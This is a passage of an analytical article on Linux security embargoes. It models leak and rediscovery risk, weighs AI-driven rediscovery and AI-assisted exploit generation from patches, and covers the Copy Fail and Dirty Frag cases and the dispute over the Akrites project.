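If one member is a spy who passes on everything, p is 1 for that member and the chance of escape is 100 per cent, whatever the other 99 do. Keeping the spy out lowers the chance to about 9.5 or 55.1 per cent. Vetting is therefore worth much more than the table suggests to a group that a spy is trying to join, provided that the vetting can recognise the spy.

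Leaks can also have a common cause. A break-in at the server that runs a mailing list exposes every member's copy at once, and one reporting law may cover several members. The model also treats all escapes as equally harmful, but an intelligence service that quietly uses a flaw against three targets does less widespread harm than someone who publishes an exploit, and a leak on the last day of an embargo matters less than one on the first.

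The model also doesn't account for users whose distributions are excluded from a smaller group. At 5 per cent a day, cutting the list from 100 distributions to 30 lowers the risk of early escape by about three percentage points, but the other 70 would start preparing fixes only on the day attackers could start studying the patch.

A smaller group may also need a longer embargo, because fewer people are working on the repair. In May 2026, Emily Shepherd argued on the oss-security mailing list that the Linux kernel's small security team should receive all reports and bring in others only as needed. Under the kernel's documented process, reporters should instead contact the maintainers of the affected code, who are all treated as trusted. Kroah-Hartman replied that these maintainers were the people who could fix the code quickly, and that forcing a tiny group to do all the work "does not scale".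 He also asked whether anything was leaking under the existing process.

### How often outsiders find the same flaw

Rediscovery seemed rare before AI tools. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effects on vulnerability research, cites a 2017 RAND Corporation estimate that others find about 5.7 per cent of privately held flaws each year, or roughly 0.016 per cent a day. At that rate, rediscovery would raise the risk in the example only from 9.5 to 9.7 per cent, so a group at the time could reasonably concentrate on its members.

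In the spring of 2026, by contrast, maintainers described different people often finding the same flaws. Clemens Lang of Red Hat reported that independent groups using AI were finding the same flaws within a single embargo. Kroah-Hartman said that the kernel team received duplicate reports within the few days it took to merge a fix. According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, flaws found with AI surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". At Samba, a file-sharing project, Douglas Bagnall estimated that people reported perhaps a third of valid security flaws more than once.

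Bagnall didn't say how far apart the reports were. If the second report always came within 14 days, a one-third share would correspond to a rate of about 2.9 per cent a day. If it took up to 90 days, the rate would be nearer 0.5 per cent. Both rates are far above RAND's figure, but they count people who reported what they found, which does not break an embargo. The model's r covers only finders who attack or publish, and nobody can count the attackers who say nothing. The PHP flaws of October 2026 show that both kinds of finder can discover the same flaw at around the same time. Three parties reported one of the flaws within six weeks, according to Lbath and colleagues, and somebody tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

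Experiments have had mixed results on how easily AI can find a known flaw again. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) used 95 flaws that an AI tool from their company, AISLE, had already found in eight open-source projects. They gave the files containing the flaws to ten cheap models, five of them with open weights, without describing what was wrong. Each model made four attempts under each of two set-ups. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, and all ten together found 85.

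That result probably overstates what an outsider would find. AISLE sells tools of this kind, the flaws were already public and could have been in the models' training data, and an attacker would first have to work out which files to examine. When given some background on the code, the median model found 81 per cent of the JavaScript flaws but only 31 per cent of those in C, the language of the Linux kernel and much of the software that linux-distros deals with.

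*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) reported much poorer results for six flaws connected to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Three models were again given the right file, and each had three attempts at every flaw. They succeeded in 6 of 54 attempts, all on the same two flaws. The models often chose something else in the file that looked suspicious. GPT-5.5 accounted for five of the successes, and newer models would probably do better.

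Jacob Bachmeyer argued on oss-security that any AI model would give a similar result to another person who asked a similar question. Neither experiment supports a claim that strong. In *HoF-Bench*, a model that found a flaw in any of four identical attempts usually missed it in at least one other. But Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, pointed out that a determined person could run a small model several times. Repeated attempts did help in *HoF-Bench*, where four attempts found 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one.

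More people are also looking for vulnerabilities. CVE records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. First-time finders received 70 per cent of the credits. Few records list the tool used, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. But each additional finder could discover a vulnerability that a private group is trying to keep secret.

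The evidence therefore supports a high r for flaws that current tools find easily, and a much lower r for flaws that take luck or expert guidance to find. A group cannot be sure which kind it has, but a second independent report is a strong sign that the flaw is easy to find.

### From a public fix to a working attack

The period between a fix's publication and its installation is becoming more dangerous, because AI can help attackers turn a patch into an exploit.

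*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) describes an automated system that reads public Linux patches and tries to attack Android phones that do not yet have them. Starting from 152 flaws, it reproduced 38 and produced working exploits for 17. The median exploit took 14.3 hours of an AI agent's time and cost $321, using only publicly available models. Fixes for those 17 flaws took a median of 181 days to get from the Linux kernel to Google's Pixel phones. The Pixel delay is an extreme case, but *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) notes that kernel fixes often take dozens of days to reach the systems people use.

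Records of real attacks do not yet show the same acceleration. Lbath and colleagues examined flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their publication. The median time between publication and listing was two to five days each year from 2022 to 2026, with no clear trend. The researchers suggest that attackers may not be using AI at scale yet, or may be using it in ways that such lists do not capture. The security firm Mandiant, using a different measure, estimated that in 2025 the average attack came a week before the patch.

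If attackers do become this fast, leaving a distribution out of the group will put its users at greater risk, because the first exploit may appear while the distribution is still testing the fix. Faster exploits are therefore a reason to let more defenders prepare during the embargo, even though the risk of rediscovery is a reason to shorten it.

### How CVE-2026-31431 became public

The Linux kernel flaw CVE-2026-31431, or Copy Fail, caused serious trouble in April 2026 even though no vetted group had leaked it. It let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. It affected most distributions released since 2017, according to UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026). The security company Xint found the flaw and reported it privately.

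| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Xint reports the flaw to the kernel security team |
| 27 March | A message on a public kernel mailing list mentions "page-cache exposure" |
| 1 April | Developers add the fix to the public kernel code |
| 22 April | The flaw receives its CVE number |
| 25 April | The kernel's CVE team rates it 7.8 out of 10 for severity |
| 29 April | Xint publishes the flaw |
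| 30 April | A working exploit is public, and UCLA warns of reported attacks |

The fix was public for 28 days before Xint published, but distributions had little reason to pick it out. Solar Designer counted 168 flaws that the CVE team had rated on 25 April alone, with scores from 7.1 to 9.8. This flaw's score of 7.8 was ordinary among them, and its description did not mention that an exploit existed.

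In a post quoted by Sam James of the Gentoo distribution, Xint's Brian Pak said the company had given the kernel security team a fully working exploit with its report. Pak had since learned that such details do not automatically reach distributions. Kroah-Hartman did not remember whether the report had included an exploit, but said it would have made no difference because the team gives nobody advance notice.

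Xint could have written to linux-distros itself after 1 April. The kernel's documentation discourages this, and Kroah-Hartman has said that doing so causes more problems than it is worth. In March the security company Qualys had decided to stop notifying linux-distros about kernel flaws because coordinating with two groups whose policies conflicted had become too difficult, although it had found the list's patch testing clearly useful. Solar Designer asked the kernel team to warn the list directly about the most serious flaws, ideally a week before publication.

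In the model's terms, no distributions had advance notice, so none could leak. But the people who most needed to know about the flaw did not recognise it, while any attacker who read kernel changes closely had four weeks to spot it. UCLA did not report when the attacks began, so it is unclear whether anyone used that time.

A developer named Trevor, who also goes by _SiCK, did read the changes closely a week later, and Trevor's exploit ended the Dirty Frag embargo on 7 May, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Trevor had found the flaw in a public code change, without using AI or knowing about the embargo, and told iTnews, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into". If that account is right, no member of linux-distros was to blame, and stricter vetting would not have helped.

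The blog post *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* argues that AI will make such discoveries more common. Kernel developers have long relied on fixing flaws quietly among thousands of other changes. AI can now check every change with little effort, and the search is more worthwhile because a larger share of the changes fix security flaws. The post also suggests that long embargoes are working badly, which leaves short ones as the obvious compromise.

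### The dispute over Akrites

Akrites keeps its reports secret until a fix is ready, and sometimes longer. Jonathan Corbet of the Linux news site LWN questioned this soon after Akrites launched, arguing that flaws found by AI models are not secret and that treating them as secret might only delay the fixes. One person who replied wanted finders to publish each flaw immediately, along with a proposed patch.

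Several kernel developers had already reached similar conclusions about their own work. Tarreau now merges and publishes fixes without waiting, and leaves unneeded details out of the description. He thinks embargoes work against security because users stay exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called flaws found by AI "pretty much by definition not secret", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. He also complained about wasted effort, since people who report to a private list cannot see that somebody else has already reported the same flaw. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle listed the makers of three DNS servers among other maintainers who seemed to agree.

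A reader posting as bluca disputed Corbet's premise, arguing that once the easy flaws are gone, finding a real problem takes both a leading model and someone who knows the project and guides the model carefully. David and Gervais obtained poor results on difficult flaws, which gives bluca's argument some support. Another reader thought a short period of secrecy would let maintainers look for similar mistakes elsewhere in their code.

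The Linux Foundation's case for secrecy rests mainly on what happens after a fix is released. Attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch, so Akrites intends to judge itself by how many systems have installed a fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites*. Bagnall made a related point about Samba, saying that even if AI has made flaws harder to keep secret, it has also made it more important for everyone to patch at the same time.

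Secrecy might also spare maintainers some work. Maintainers of a popular library can receive the same flaw "described five different ways from five reporters in one week", according to Akrites' website, as quoted by David A. Wheeler of the Linux Foundation. Akrites plans to combine such duplicates and prepare patches, and some evidence suggests this kind of preparation helps. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed 5 to 26 per cent of flaws reported in bulk, compared with 58 to 94 per cent of those from programmes that selected their reports, though the programmes also differed in other ways. The Linux Foundation has promised that Akrites will fix critical packages that have no active maintainer.

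But the example of the five reporters also supports Corbet's argument. Five reports in a week is about 0.7 a day. If one person kept such a flaw to use in an attack for every twenty who reported it, r would be 3.6 per cent a day, and Akrites could do nothing about that person.

The two sides disagree mainly about r, the rediscovery rate, and they may have different flaws in mind. Suppose a case team of ten people holds a flaw for 90 days, and each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it. At RAND's old rediscovery rate, the flaw has about a 2 per cent chance of escaping early. At a rate of 5 per cent a day, the chance is 99 per cent. Akrites' small case teams keep n low, but T is long because they receive flaws before anyone has written a fix. Ninety days is realistic because, in a sample of flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, the median time to a fix has been 96 to 119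 days every year since 2016.

A single rule for every flaw therefore makes little sense. Akrites is well placed to notice when two unconnected people report the same flaw. It could then treat that flaw as nearly public and release the fix as soon as it works, while keeping flaws that only one person has reported secret for longer. Its launch documents do not describe such a policy.

### Measures that act after admission

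Groups can also reduce the risk from members they have already admitted. The table ranks five measures by how much they could lower the chance of early escape in the example, assuming outsiders find flaws at 5 per cent a day.

| Rank | Measure | Term it changes | Possible effect on the 55.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shorter embargoes | T | 36.2% at 7 days; 18.1% at 2 days |
| 2 | Less detail per member | n, counting only members with usable detail | 51.8% if 30 of 100 get it |
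| 3 | Traceable copies | p | 52.8% if they halve p |
| 4 | Logging | p | Probably less than traceable copies on a mailing list, more on a hosted system |
| 5 | Expulsion | n and p, for later flaws only | None for the flaw that leaked |

Shortening the embargo comes first because it is the only measure here that reduces the risk from outsiders. It can only be shortened so far, because distributions need time to build and test their fixes. If r were below about 1 per cent a day, giving full details to only 30 members would do more good than halving the embargo.

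Limiting detail works even against a dishonest member, who cannot leak what they never received. Microsoft, for example, withholds exploit code from members in countries with reporting laws. But people can still learn where to look from a vague warning. If a member mentions that an important fix for a certain library is due on Tuesday, somebody with an AI tool can spend the weekend searching that library. The chance of rediscovery (r) may therefore rise as the number of members given the details (n) falls.

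Traceable copies discourage leaks because a member knows that a published file could be traced back to them. They do not work if the leaker describes the flaw in their own words or an attacker uses the file privately. Logging has a similar weakness on a mailing list, where nobody can see what members do with a message after reading it. An AI company, however, can log every request to a hosted model and may spot a stolen account while the thief is still using it.

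Expulsion comes last because it happens after the damage is done and requires the group to know who was responsible. But for a group with a spy, it would be the most valuable of the five measures, because removing a member who leaks everything does more than any improvement in the other 99 members. Traceable copies and logs are worth having partly because they could identify that member.
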